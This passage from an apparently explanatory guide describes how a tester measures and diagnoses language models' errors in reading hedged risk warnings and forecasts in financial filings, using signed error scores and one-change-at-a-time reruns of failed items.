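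Which model is safer depends on the text. If 70% of the claims in a risk factor section are generic and each of the other kinds makes up 10%, Model A's mean signed error is 0.7 × 0.12, or +0.084, while Model B's is −0.012. For an analyst who reads only forecasts, Model A's mean signed error is zero and Model B's is −0.12.

The tester can count mistakes about status, severity and conditions separately, and split each count by the direction of the mistake. For status, for example, the tester can report how many past breaches a model described as hypothetical and how many hypothetical breaches it described as past.

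### Finding the cause of an error

The scorecard shows where a model goes wrong. To find out why, the tester can change one feature of the failed items at a time and rerun them. The mean signed errors below continue the example. Both models originally had instructions to act as a cautious credit analyst.

| Change to the item | Cause it tests | Model A, generic warnings | Model B, forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
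| None | | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Plain definitions replace technical terms | Vocabulary | +0.12 | −0.11 |
| The text states how likely the event is | Probability | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| The text states whether the event has happened | Status | +0.11 | −0.12 |
| The model sees only the relevant sentences | Omission | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Neutral instructions replace the analyst's role | Prompt | +0.08 | −0.12 |

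Model A's main error is treating "may" as a high probability. Most of this error disappears when the warning says that the event is about as likely as at similar companies. The analyst's role makes the error somewhat worse. Model B interprets a caution correctly when it is next to a forecast but misses it in a full filing. The other differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, so the tester should compare them with the noise floor before interpreting them.

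The reductions for one model may not add up to its original error, because two changes can correct the same mistake. The edits can also change the right answer, so any likelihood they state should come from the panel's range, and the panel should relabel a sample of the edited passages.

When a summary omits a condition, a direct question can show whether the model misunderstood the passage or just left the condition out. For example, if a summary leaves out a pending permit, the tester can give the model the source paragraph and ask what the forecast depends on. A model that mentions the permit understood the passage but omitted the condition from its summary, while one that can't answer didn't understand the passage.

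Each cause needs a different remedy. Model A might improve if given figures for how often such events happen in the industry, while Model B might improve if told to first list every caution attached to a forecast. The tester should try the remedies on new passages, since instructions adjusted to fix known failures will seem more effective on those items than on other filings.
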